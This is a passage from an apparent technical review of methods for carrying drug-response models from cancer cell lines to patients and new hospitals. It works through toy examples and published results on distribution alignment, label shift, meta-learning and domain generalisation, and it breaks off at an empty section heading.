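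Let x be the activity of one gene that predicts response to a drug. Cell lines have values spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 respond. Patients have values spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 respond. The rule "responds if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for everyone, so J is 0. The encoder then adds 1 to every cell line's value and subtracts 1 from every patient's.

| Group | x | Representation | Responds? |
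|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines, lower half | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| Cell lines, upper half | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 1 | Yes |
| Patients, lower half | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Patients, upper half | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | No |

Both groups now range evenly from 0 to 1, so D is 0 and no domain classifier can do better than chance. A head that predicts response above 0.5 is right for every cell line and wrong for every patient. No other head does better overall, because at each value of the representation the right answer for a cell line is the wrong answer for a patient, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The bound still holds, but because J has risen from 0 to 1, it only limits the target error to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

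Without alignment, a model that predicted response for every x above −0.5 would have been wrong for half the patients, so alignment doubled the error. The example began as a covariate shift, in which one rule fitted both groups, but the encoder turned it into a concept shift.

Ordinary preprocessing has the same effect as this seemingly contrived encoder. The cell lines average −0.5 and the patients 1.5. Subtracting each dataset's own average, the first step of the simplest batch correction, aligns the two groups in the same wrong way.

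A better encoder would instead replace each patient's value x by 2 − x. The patients' values would again be spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the responders would now be above 0.5, and the same head would classify every patient correctly. Both encoders have a source error of 0 and a D of 0, so we cannot tell which is correct from the training loss or from any number of unlabelled patients. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that, to their knowledge, this problem affected every adversarial alignment method proposed up to then.

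### Different response rates

In the interval example, half of each group responds. When the response rates differ, perfect alignment forces errors whichever encoder the modeller finds.

Suppose half the cell lines respond but only a fifth of the patients. After perfect alignment the head receives the same distribution of representations from both groups, so it predicts response for the same share p of each. Within a group, the error rate is at least the gap between the predicted share and the true one. If the head predicts that 50% respond and only 20% do, at least 30% of its predictions are wrong. Therefore

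ε_S + ε_T ≥ |0.5 − p| + |p − 0.2| ≥ 0.30

| Share predicted to respond (p) | Lowest possible error, cell lines | Lowest possible error, patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this result for a different problem, fairness between demographic groups, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a predictor gives positive predictions to two groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' actual rates of positive outcomes.

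Training on labelled cell lines pushes the error on them towards zero, so most of the combined error of 0.30 falls on the patients. Of 100 patients, the head predicts that 50 will respond, but at most 20 of those do, so at least 30 predictions are wrong. Predicting that nobody responds would be wrong for only 20.

Imperfect alignment lowers the limit. If the predicted shares in the two groups differ by 0.10, the errors must add up to at least 0.20. Zhao and colleagues had proved an information-theoretic limit of this kind, but it is much weaker, at about 0.04 even with perfect alignment in this example.

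These limits apply to error rates, but most drug-response papers report AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. If the aligned model still ranks responders above non-responders, flagging only the top fifth of patients would remove the forced errors. But the modeller would need to know the response rate, which the label-shift calculation cannot recover after perfect alignment. Perfect alignment makes the share of positive predictions equal in the two groups, so the calculation would return 50%.

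In real data, the gap in response rates between cell lines and patients varies widely by drug. In the CODE-AE tests, 44% of cell lines and 40% of patients responded to gemcitabine, compared with 3% and 59% for fluorouracil. If the tumours used for alignment had the patients' 59% response rate, perfect alignment would force the fluorouracil error rates on cell lines and tumours to add up to at least 0.55. Part of such a gap comes from the modeller's choice of dose-response cutoff for calling a cell line responsive.

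Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in real training runs, using DANN to transfer digit recognition between image collections in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. A modeller without target labels could not have observed the decline.

### Alignment when the outcomes differ

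The mismatch between IC50 and RECIST labels gives alignment another way to fail, and *scATD* includes a direct test. Its version scATD-sf takes representations from scFoundation, while scATD-gf takes them from Geneformer, another single-cell foundation model. Both align patients with cell lines by a fixed formula, which gives each number in the patients' representations the cell lines' mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c:

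x_aligned = σ_c (x − μ_t) / σ_t + μ_c

Here μ_t and σ_t are the patients' own mean and standard deviation. The models learned from IC50-based labels in cell lines and then predicted RECIST responses in TCGA patients. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Alignment | Breast cancer, paclitaxel | Pancreatic cancer, gemcitabine |
|---|---|---|---|
| scATD-sf | No | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| scATD-sf | Yes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
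| scATD-gf | No | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| scATD-gf | Yes | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Alignment brought the distributions of scATD-sf's representations closer together, as intended, but AUROC fell in three of the four comparisons and rose only to chance level in the fourth. Alignment did raise scATD-sf's F1 from 0 for both cancers to 0.29 and 0.48, although the model ranked patients less accurately. The F1 of 0 meant that the unaligned model found no true positives at its standard threshold.

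The paper's experiment with 24 RECIST-labelled patients can't show whether alignment works once both datasets define the outcome in the same way. It included only two non-responders. It also had no run without alignment, so the gain to an AUROC of 0.81 could come entirely from the labels. There was also much less to align, because source and target were both TCGA patients. The unaligned model trained on cell lines had already reached an AUROC of 0.76, and its AUPRC of 0.48 was higher than the aligned model's 0.39.

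The paper's 16 single-cell datasets provide better support. Their labels, like the cell lines' labels, mostly reflect whether cells survived exposure to a drug, and removing alignment lowered scATD-gf's AUROC in 12 of the 16 datasets.

### When alignment and response prediction conflict

Alignment can also damage what the model learns from the cell lines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *TRACER*. Their model learns drug responses from GDSCv2 while an alignment loss pulls cell lines towards TCGA tumours, particularly those with the same cancer type, similar mutations or similar pathway activity.

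Each loss has a gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_r be the gradient of the response loss and g_a that of the alignment loss. The two conflict when their dot product is negative, because a step that lowers one loss then tends to raise the other. In that case TRACER removes the conflicting part of the alignment gradient and leaves the response gradient alone:

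g_a′ = g_a − (g_a · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_a is (−0.5, 1). They conflict because their dot product, −0.5, is negative. Their sum is (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on the response loss. TRACER changes g_a to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1) and keeps all of that progress. Symmetric surgery, an older approach, adjusts both gradients, which gives a sum of (0.8, 1.4) and keeps 80% of the progress.

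Wang and colleagues compared a model trained only on responses with four ways of adding alignment. They split the data by cell line five times and standardised responses within each drug so that differences in potency between drugs could not inflate the scores.

| Training | When alignment starts | Gradients adjusted in a conflict | Batches in conflict | Correlation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple joint | At once | None | 72% | 12.6% |
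| Unprotected joint | After a first stage on responses only | None | 71% | 2.9% |
| Symmetric surgery | After a first stage on responses only | Both | 74% | 1.7% |
| TRACER | After a first stage on responses only | Alignment only | 62% | 1.1% |

Most of the damage came from starting alignment too early. Delaying it cut the loss from 12.6% to 2.9%, and protecting the response gradient cut it by a further 1.8 points. The standard deviation across the splits was 1.4 points for the unprotected version and 0.7 for TRACER. The conflicts were also milder than their frequency suggests, since two unrelated gradients would conflict in about half of all batches, and TRACER removed only 2.2% of the alignment gradient on average.

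Even with protection, alignment did not make the model more accurate on cell lines. TRACER's correlation with measured responses was 0.5125 with alignment and 0.5179 without it. This small loss is not a serious concern, because alignment is meant to improve predictions for patients.

Wang and colleagues had no patient outcomes to test against, only indirect evidence, so it is unknown whether alignment improved predictions for patients. In tumours kept out of the alignment, the similarity in cancer-related pathway activity between a tumour and its five nearest cell lines rose from 0.31 to 0.43. But the alignment loss rewards similar pathway activity, so this rise mostly confirms that training worked. For 8 of 31 known pairings of drug and cancer type, including dabrafenib and melanoma, the cancer type was significantly over-represented among the 600 patients with the highest predicted sensitivity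 to the drug. However, cancer type was also part of the alignment, and the model could have learned the link between dabrafenib and melanoma from cell lines alone.

### Repairs and what they assume

Conditional alignment matches responders with responders and non-responders with non-responders, instead of matching the two datasets as wholes. Since the patients have no labels, their outcome frequencies must be estimated. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates the target's outcome frequencies during training with the label-shift formula, then reweights the source samples before aligning. If 50% of cell lines and 20% of patients respond, responding cell lines get a weight of 0.4 and the others 1.6. The reweighted cell lines then also have a 20% response rate, so perfect alignment no longer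 forces errors.

They tested this on VisDA, a benchmark for adapting models from synthetic to real images. To create a label shift, they kept only 30% of the source images in half of the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Original classes | Label shift added |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| DANN with estimated weights | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| DANN with the true weights | 64.2 | 62.1 |

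The label shift reduced DANN's gain over no adaptation from 13.5 points to 3.9, and reweighting recovered most of the lost gain. Each score is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, so it is higher than a modeller without target labels could expect.

*RLSbench* (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on over 500 pairs of datasets, including images, text and tables, and also found that many failed when class proportions changed. Balancing the classes during training and then correcting the final classifier for the estimated target proportions often recovered 2 to 10 points of accuracy, and made less than 0.5 points of difference when class proportions stayed the same.

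Conditional alignment assumes that responders' representations have the same distribution in both datasets, and that non-responders' representations do too. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted datasets achieves this if the representations fall into separate regions, each with a single outcome that is the same in both datasets. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it implies that a perfect predictor exists. Drug-response models with AUROCs around 0.7 are far from separating outcomes this cleanly.

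Models with private features, such as CODE-AE, also assume that the differences between dish and body have no effect on response, because the prediction head uses only the shared features. If the tissue around a tumour protects it from a drug, a model that treats signs of that tissue as private will not account for the protection. The limit from different response rates still applies when source and target have separate encoders. Zhao and colleagues prove this for their version of the limit, as long as the representations match.

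Relaxed matching drops the requirement that the two distributions be equal. Wu and colleagues require only that no representation be more than 1 + β times as common among patients as among cell lines. If 50% of cell lines and 20% of patients respond, a β of 0.6 is enough to allow a perfect model, because non-responders are 1.6 times as common among patients. The modeller has to choose β without knowing the patients' response rate, and a larger β weakens the guarantee because one term in the upper bound on target error is β times the source error. Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, match only the range of representations that occur, ignoring how common each is. Their method withstood label shift better than the other alignment methods they tested.

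Relaxed matching assumes that cell lines cover every kind of patient, and that the encoder places each patient among cell lines with the same outcome. Wu and colleagues can guarantee the second only under further conditions, such as that the encoder keeps similar profiles close together and that the outcomes are clearly separated in the original data.

Protecting gradients relies on whatever predicts response in cell lines also predicting it in patients. TRACER's rule would therefore protect even a marker like IGF1R, whose link to tamoxifen response reverses in patients.

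None of these repairs would prevent the failure in the interval example. The response rates are equal, so conditional alignment gives every cell line a weight of 1. Private features can record which dataset a sample came from, which is all a decoder needs to rebuild x. Every representation is equally common in both groups, so relaxed matching has nothing to correct. The wrong encoder has no source error, so the response loss does not penalize it. A single patient with a known outcome would reveal the mistake, since the wrong encoder misclassifies every patient. Real outcomes are noisier, so a modeller would need more than one.

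## Adapting with a few labelled patients

With only ten or twenty labelled patients, a modeller can change a network slightly before it overfits. Ordinary pre-training doesn't account for this limit, because it optimises the weights to predict well across all the source data. Meta-learning instead optimises them so that the network is easy to adapt with a few new samples.

### Training a starting point

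The best-known form of meta-learning is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. It works with any model trained by gradient descent. The modeller divides the source data into tasks, such as one per tissue, and trains the model to adapt to a small dataset from each.

1. Draw some samples from task i and split them into a support set S and a query set Q.
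2. Make the inner update. Starting from the shared weights θ, take one gradient step, or a few, on the support set with step size α:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L_S(θ)

3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on the query set, which the inner update did not use.
4. Make the outer update. After a batch of tasks, change the shared weights so that the adapted weights would have done better, with step size β:

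θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L_Q(θᵢ′)

5. Repeat with new batches. For a new task, start from the final θ and take the same few steps on its labelled samples.

The gradient in step 4 is taken with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation. By the chain rule, each task with one inner step contributes

(I − αH) ∇L_Q(θᵢ′)

where H holds the second derivatives of the support loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves. If a single step nearly solves a task, both factors are small, so that task has little effect on the starting point.

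### One gene, two tissues

Suppose a model predicts drug response as θx, where x is the activity of one gene. In tissue A the gene has no effect on response, so the best θ is 0. In tissue B the best θ is 1, and the gene's activity varies twice as much. Leaving out noise, half the mean squared error in each tissue is

L_A = ½θ² and L_B = 2(θ − 1)²

The curvatures are 1 and 4. Pooling the two tissues minimises L_A + L_B, which gives θ = 0.8. This is close to the best value for B because an error of the same size increases the loss more in B than in A.

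With a step size of 0.2, one gradient step multiplies the distance from a tissue's best value by 1 − 0.2 × curvature, which is 0.8 in tissue A and 0.2 in tissue B. The total loss after one step is therefore 0.32θ² + 0.08(θ − 1)². Meta-learning chooses the starting point that minimises this total, θ = 0.2.

| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Loss in A after it | Loss in B after it | Total after it |
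|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, θ = 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| Meta-learning, θ = 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

One step removes most of the error in B from either starting point, so it is better to start near A, where a step removes less of the error. Before adaptation, the meta-learned model is over three times worse than the pooled one. If the curvatures were equal, a step would shrink both distances by the same factor, and the two methods would give the same starting point.

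The advantage also depends on which tissue the new patients resemble. If they all resemble tissue B, the pooled start is better, with a loss of 0.003 compared with 0.051.

### How many samples the example needs

The example has so far assumed perfect gradients. Suppose instead that each tissue supplies n labelled samples and the response has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of θ from those samples alone has a variance of 1/n in A and 1/(4n) in B. One step moves θ 20% of the way towards that estimate in A and 80% in B, so θ takes on 4% of the estimate's variance in A and 64% in B. This adds 0.34/n to the total loss. Fine-tuning until the loss on the samples stops falling reaches that estimate from any starting point, so its total loss is 1/n.

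| Labelled samples per tissue | Pooled model, unadapted | Pooled start, one step | Meta-learned start, one step | Fine-tuning to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.548 | 0.404 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.276 | 0.132 | 0.200 |
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.222 | 0.078 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.211 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

Meta-learning has the lowest error with two to about ten samples. With one sample, it is no better than using the pooled model unchanged, and beyond ten, ordinary fine-tuning has lower error. A real network has far more weights than a few dozen patients can determine, so its starting point should still matter at larger sample sizes than in this example.

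### TCRP

*Few-shot learning creates predictive models of drug response* (Ma, Fong and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to cancer drugs with a neural network called TCRP. During training, the network treats each tissue as a separate task and learns to adapt from one to the next. The modeller then tunes it with a few samples from the new setting. Ma and colleagues report that it adapted quickly to tissues absent from training, tumour cells taken from patients, and patient-derived xenografts.

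The first of these tests also covered gene knockouts, where the model predicts how much disabling a gene harms a cell line. According to Broad Institute's *TCRP*, a code repository that attempts to reproduce this part, the inputs for each disabled gene are limited to mutations and the expression of related genes, such as those whose activity rises and falls with it. This leaves fewer weights to adjust using the few samples. The main result is a curve of the correlation between predicted and measured effects against the number of samples from the new tissue, which ranges from one to ten in the repository.

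The Broad Institute team found that the number of tissues tested in the published code depended on the number of adaptation samples. A curve of performance against sample count could therefore rise or fall because the tissues changed, whether or not the extra samples helped. The team added an option that keeps the selection fixed to tissues with at least 15 cell lines, a threshold similar to the original paper's.

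### An independent re-test

Emily So, Grace Yu and colleagues at the University of Toronto published an independent test of TCRP in 2023. The project came out of a student challenge to reproduce published research, run by the university's Data Sciences Institute. According to the institute, the group wanted to confirm TCRP's performance on the original data and to try it on a larger collection of laboratory and clinical-trial data.

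TCRP still outperformed other methods on the original data, but by a smaller margin than Ma and colleagues had reported, according to *Reproducibility and Reusability of Few-shot Learning for Transfer Drug Response Prediction*, a summary on Yu's website. In most of the new settings, which included clinical trials, TCRP also performed best. One example followed paclitaxel from cell lines through xenografts to trials.

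This is better support than most methods in this field have, because another group ran the code on data the developers had not chosen, including data from patients treated in trials. But TCRP was compared only with established statistical and machine learning methods, so its lead could come from its network or its choice of inputs as well as from meta-learning. Only a comparison with the same network, pre-trained and fine-tuned in the ordinary way, would separate these explanations.

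The other weakness is how the group chose its settings. According to the instructions for the code, bhklab's *Reusability Report* (2023), users should find the run with the best TCRP correlation for each drug and replace the current result with it. The instructions describe no such step for the rival methods. If that correlation comes from the same samples as the final score, this choice inflates TCRP's results, as choosing a checkpoint on the test patients does. Overbeek and colleagues add that So's group judged reusability mainly by accuracy. The group discussed at length the difficulties of adapting the code but had no criteria for scoring them.

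### metaDRP

*Fast-adapting graph neural network with prior knowledge for drug response prediction* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced metaDRP, a model that narrows each task to one drug in one tissue, because responses to 261 of 273 drugs in GDSCv1 differed significantly between tissues. The model trained on 1,503 of these tasks. Each round used 10 cell lines per task for the inner update and 20 for the outer update. Two inner steps worked better than one, and further steps gave almost no improvement.

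On 266 held-out tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged about 0.50 within a task. One labelled sample lowered this correlation compared with using none, as in the gene example. More samples helped, but the total gain over the unadapted model was only about 4%.

That small gain suggests metaDRP relies little on adaptation. In the gene example, the meta-learned starting point predicted poorly before its first adaptation step. metaDRP's starting point was already good, so most of its accuracy probably comes from what it learned across the 1,503 tasks.

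Guo, Lv and colleagues did include the comparison needed to isolate meta-learning. They trained an identical network conventionally, with and without fine-tuning on the target samples, and metaDRP beat both versions on every measure. This supports MAML within one cell-line screen. Other comparisons are weaker:

- Ridge regression, random forests and support vector machines learned only from the few target samples, so they were target-only models. Beating them shows that the source data helped.
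- metaDRP's average correlation within a drug was 0.03 higher than that of TGSA, the best published rival. But the metaDRP figure covers all of the screen's tasks, including those used for meta-training, while TGSA's comes from cross-validation.
- The held-out tasks involved cell lines that had appeared in training with other drugs. A baseline that predicts each line's average response to those drugs, which did well in Heo's tests, was missing.

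The next test used tumour cells from breast cancer xenografts, with 75 drugs and 20 tumour models. Pooled across drugs, the rank correlation rose from 0.38 with no labelled samples to 0.54 with five. Much of this gain could come from learning how potent each drug is in the new laboratory. When each drug was assessed separately, accuracy improved for 45 of the 75. If adaptation had no effect and accuracy was equally likely to rise or fall for each drug, it would rise for 45 or more about 5% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the drugs as independent, although all were tested on the same 20 tumours.

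Without adaptation, metaDRP's AUROC on TCGA patients was above 0.5 for 7 of 11 drugs, where guessing would give five or six. Its predictions separated responders from non-responders significantly only for cisplatin. It did better than two earlier networks and slightly worse than TGSA and PaccMann.

Fine-tuning on ten samples raised the AUROC for 6 of 9 drugs, but these samples came from laboratory data, so the test doesn't measure the value of a few labelled patients. Fine-tuning may even have done some harm. Before it, the network gave high importance to DHFR, a known target of the drug pemetrexed, in three of eight lung tumours. Afterwards it did so in only one, although the AUROC for pemetrexed had improved.

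### MetaComb

Doctors often combine cancer drugs, but there are far more possible pairs than anyone can test. *MetaComb* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a pair will work on a given cell line or patient sample. It treats each cell line as a task, and trained on 127 cell lines with more than 50 tested pairs each, using 25 pairs for the inner update and 25 for the outer one. The targets were 13 cell lines with 10 to 50 tested pairs, and three patients with a rare leukaemia.

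The MetaComb study compared three ways of training the same network on the same data. The pooled model trained on the source data and the target's labelled samples together. Ordinary transfer trained on the pooled source data, then fine-tuned on the target's labelled samples. MetaComb replaced the pooled pre-training with MAML.

| Method | AUROC, cell lines with little data | AUROC, three patients |
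|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.66 | Below MetaComb |
| Ordinary transfer | 0.71 | About 0.66 |
| MetaComb | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(The 0.66 for ordinary transfer in patients follows from the reported gain of 7.4%.)

The last two rows give the cleanest evidence for meta-learning here, because they differ only in the starting point. The patient column is much less certain than the other. Each of the three patients had 35 tested pairs, and half were used for fine-tuning, which leaves about 53 test pairs in total, so a gap of 0.05 is well within sampling error. Guo, Li and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that it cannot support claims about other patients or cancers. They also report that MetaComb kept its lead when they changed the threshold for an effective pair.

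The labels also differ from those in the TCGA tests. A laboratory exposed each patient's blood cells to drug pairs in a dish. The model received about half of each patient's results and predicted the other half. A hospital could do this for a new patient in the time it takes to run the tests, without outcomes from earlier patients. But the model predicts how cells respond in a dish, and evidence that such tests predict a patient's own response is still limited.

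Another combination model, MetaSynergy, changes fewer weights. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot drug synergy prediction via rapid cross-tier adaptation meta-optimization*, argue that MAML's gradients become unstable when a model has very many dimensions. They first pre-train the encoder on cell lines with plentiful data, then update only the prediction network in the inner loop and in the final fine-tuning on a new cell line. With 5, 10 or 30 labelled samples, MetaSynergy beat most rival methods. Its errors were larger where cell lines differed more from each other, as expected if training on some tasks prepares a model only for similar ones.

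### A re-test in immunology

PanPep, another few-shot model, is an example of how much such results can depend on the test data. T cells recognise infected or cancerous cells when receptors on their surface bind short protein fragments called peptides. PanPep predicts which receptors bind a given peptide, treating each peptide as a separate task. It adapts to a peptide using receptors known to bind it, or predicts without adaptation if fewer than five are known.

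Xu, He and Wang (2025), in *Reusability Report*, reproduced PanPep's published scores with its released weights, but its ranking against two rival tools depended on the test data. On PanPep's own test data, it beat both rivals however many binders were known for a peptide. On the separate test datasets used for the rivals, it did worse than both on peptides with many known binders, and the order of the tools changed from one dataset to the other.

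Even that win depended on how the test defined a non-binder. Databases record receptors that bind, so researchers have to make up the negative examples, in one of two ways:

- They draw random receptors from a large background collection. PanPep trained on such negatives and did well against them.
- They reshuffle the known pairs, so that a receptor known to bind one peptide becomes a negative example for another. PanPep's accuracy then fell to nearly that of guessing.

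Xu and colleagues conclude that PanPep had largely memorised which receptors appear in binding pairs. Memorisation no longer helps with reshuffled negatives, because they contain the same receptors. Drug response models have the same weakness when they score well by relying on drug averages, which describe only the drug in each pair.

PanPep again outperformed both competing methods on another test set, built from data published after PanPep. Its accuracy dropped considerably when both the receptors and the peptides were new. When it ranked all the receptors for a peptide, the top 1% contained less than a tenth of the known binders, which is far better than chance but too low for practical use.

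Xu and colleagues also retrained PanPep ten times on different splits of its original data. All ten versions outperformed the competing models, but their scores differed from one another by 1.4% to 21.6%. A study that trains a few-shot model only once could therefore report a large or small advantage depending on the split.

Adaptation clearly helped for peptides with over 100 known binders, where the model took 1,000 gradient steps. The gain was smaller for peptides with few binders, where the model took three steps on three to five examples. When Xu and colleagues extended PanPep from one chain of the receptor to both, adaptation helped only some of the retrained copies. They suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

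### Drugs that no patient has taken

Few-shot adaptation needs labelled patients, and a new drug has none until a trial starts, by which time the developers have already chosen the drug.

The first of three partial answers is to use the meta-learned model without adaptation. Guo, Lv and colleagues tested this on cell lines with 23 held-out drugs. For the drug fedratinib, the rank correlation was 0.62 without labelled samples and 0.66 with ten, so adaptation added little. But these cell lines, too, had appeared in training, and fedratinib was one of only 6 drugs with a correlation above 0.5 even with ten samples.

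The average error on these new drugs fell steadily as labelled samples were added, but drugs with smaller errors did not necessarily have better rankings. A few samples can show how strong a drug is overall without showing which cancers it works on.

The second approach is to train on patients who took other drugs, as *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors* does in the last phase of training STaR-DR. This can correct how the network encodes a tumour's profile, because the encoding is the same for every drug. But the network can't learn from these patients that surrounding tissue protects tumours from the new drug in particular.

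The third option is to test the drug on xenografts or on cells taken fresh from patients, and adapt the model to the results. These tests can begin before any trial. They bring the model closer to patients, but there are still no labels for the last step, from the laboratory to the clinic.

Rare responses make the shortage of labels worse, even for drugs in regular use. If a tenth of patients respond to a drug, there is a 35% chance that ten labelled patients include no responders, so those patients give the model no example of a responder. It takes 29 labelled patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The number of labelled responders is therefore a better guide to how well a model can adapt than the number of labelled patients.

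### When ordinary fine-tuning does as well

In the gene example, meta-learning loses its advantage when the tasks have equal curvature, when there are enough labels to fine-tune to convergence, or when the new patients resemble the tasks where pooling already works best.

The number of fine-tuning steps matters most for a fair comparison of meta-learning and ordinary transfer. MAML trains a starting point for a small, fixed number of steps, and a conventionally trained network may need more. With noise-free data, four steps from the pooled start in the example give a total loss of 0.054, lower than the 0.064 after one step from the meta-learned start. A study that gives both networks the same few steps will therefore favour meta-learning. The modeller should choose the number of steps and the step size separately for each method, using the same validation samples. MetaComb's comparison used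 the same network and data for both methods, but it isn't clear that these settings were tuned separately for ordinary transfer.

There is also evidence that ordinary fine-tuning works with few labels. STaR-DR uses no meta-learning, and pre-training gave it a clear advantage with 20 labelled TCGA samples. The most direct test would compare STaR-DR with a MAML version of the same network on the same patients, but no study here does so.

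The choice of training tasks may matter more than the algorithm. TCRP trains on transfers between tissues, metaDRP between drug and tissue pairs, and MetaComb between cell lines, all within the laboratory. None of these tasks include the changes in surrounding tissue and in how doctors measure response that come with moving to patients. Initial parameters that adapt quickly from lung to skin cell lines may therefore adapt no faster than ordinary ones to a patient's scan results.

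A modeller could narrow this gap by including tasks that cross it, for example by using cell lines for the support set and xenografts for the query set, or by treating each drug with recorded patient outcomes as a task and holding out one drug at a time. But the TCGA data used for metaDRP cover only 655 samples and 11 drugs, which would give 11 tasks, compared with the 1,503 that metaDRP trained on.

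## Models for hospitals that supplied no training data

A developer who sells a diagnostic model to hundreds of hospitals may have no patient data from most of them, not even the unlabelled data that unsupervised adaptation needs. Domain generalisation is meant for this case. The modeller trains on data from several hospitals and aims for a model that stays accurate at a hospital that supplied no data. The model can learn how hospitals differ only from differences among the training hospitals.

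### What each method minimises

Let R_e be the model's average loss on patients from training hospital e.

| Method | What it minimises | What it assumes about the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | The average loss over all training patients | The rule that best fits the pooled patients also fits its patients |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) | max R_e, the loss at the worst-off training hospital | Its patients are a mixture of those at the training hospitals |
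| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Σ (R_e + λ‖∇_w R_e‖²) | Some representation has the same relation to the outcome there as at every training hospital |
| CORAL across hospitals | Σ R_e, plus λ times the differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the representations | Patients with the same representation have the same outcome there |

Pooling is ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation. Group DRO minimises the largest R_e, where R_e is the model's loss at training hospital e. If the new hospital's patients are a mixture of the training hospitals' patients, with a share q_e resembling those of hospital e, the loss there is Σ q_e R_e, which can't exceed the largest R_e. This bound isn't guaranteed for a hospital unlike any such mixture.

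In IRM, w stands for the weights of the last layer. The gradient ∇_w R_e is zero when no small change to that layer would lower the loss at hospital e. The penalty is therefore zero only if the same last layer is best at every training hospital, which happens when a given representation implies the same probability of the outcome at each of them.

Suppose a model has to detect tumour in tissue images from two yes-or-no features, the shape of the cells and whether the stain is dark. Half the images contain tumour. Hospitals A and B happened to stain most of their tumour slides in a darker batch, while the new hospital stained most of its tumour slides in a lighter one.

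| | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell shape agrees with the diagnosis | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Dark stain agrees with the diagnosis | 90% | 80% | 10% |

A model trained on the pooled data relies on the stain, which predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images but is wrong for 90% of the images at the new hospital. Group DRO also relies on the stain, because even at hospital B it predicts the label better than cell shape does. IRM can avoid this mistake because it favours features for which the same last layer is best at every training hospital. Cell shape meets this condition because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time at every hospital, while a dark stain means a 90% chance of tumour at A and 80% at B.

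Whether IRM avoids relying on the stain depends on λ, the weight on its penalty. With the usual log loss, a model that uses only the stain has an average loss of 0.423 and a penalty of 0.0075. A model that uses only cell shape has a loss of 0.562 and no penalty, so its total is lower only if λ is above about 19. If the stain had agreed with the diagnosis 85% of the time at both hospitals, the stain-only model would also have no penalty, and its total would be lower at every λ.

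### Tumour detection at five hospitals

The standard medical test is Camelyon17, part of WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks built from real distribution shifts. It has about 456,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains any breast cancer tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data. Researchers use the fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the fifth to test the model. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most different from the rest.

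They trained the same network from scratch with each method, ten times over. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Three seen hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

None of the special methods beat pooling at the fifth hospital. Results from runs that differed only in their random starting point had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. The ten-run averages have standard errors of 2 to 2.6 points, so CORAL was clearly worse than pooling, but Group DRO may have been no different.

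CORAL and IRM did best at the fourth hospital and worst at the fifth, so performance at one extra hospital was a poor basis for choosing a method. Tuning also picked the smallest available penalty weight for each method, which was 1 for IRM. In the stain example, IRM with a weight of 1 would still rely on the stain. These results are therefore weak evidence about how IRM performs with a strong penalty, but a modeller without data from the fifth hospital had no reason to choose a strong penalty.

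Most of the loss at the fifth hospital came from the shift rather than from images that were harder to classify. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, more than any algorithm in the table achieved.

High accuracy at the training hospitals is almost no help in choosing a model for a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), among models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the unseen hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Ordinary training from scratch has not improved since. A re-run of the baseline in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reached 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, but 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth.

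### What unlabelled slides added

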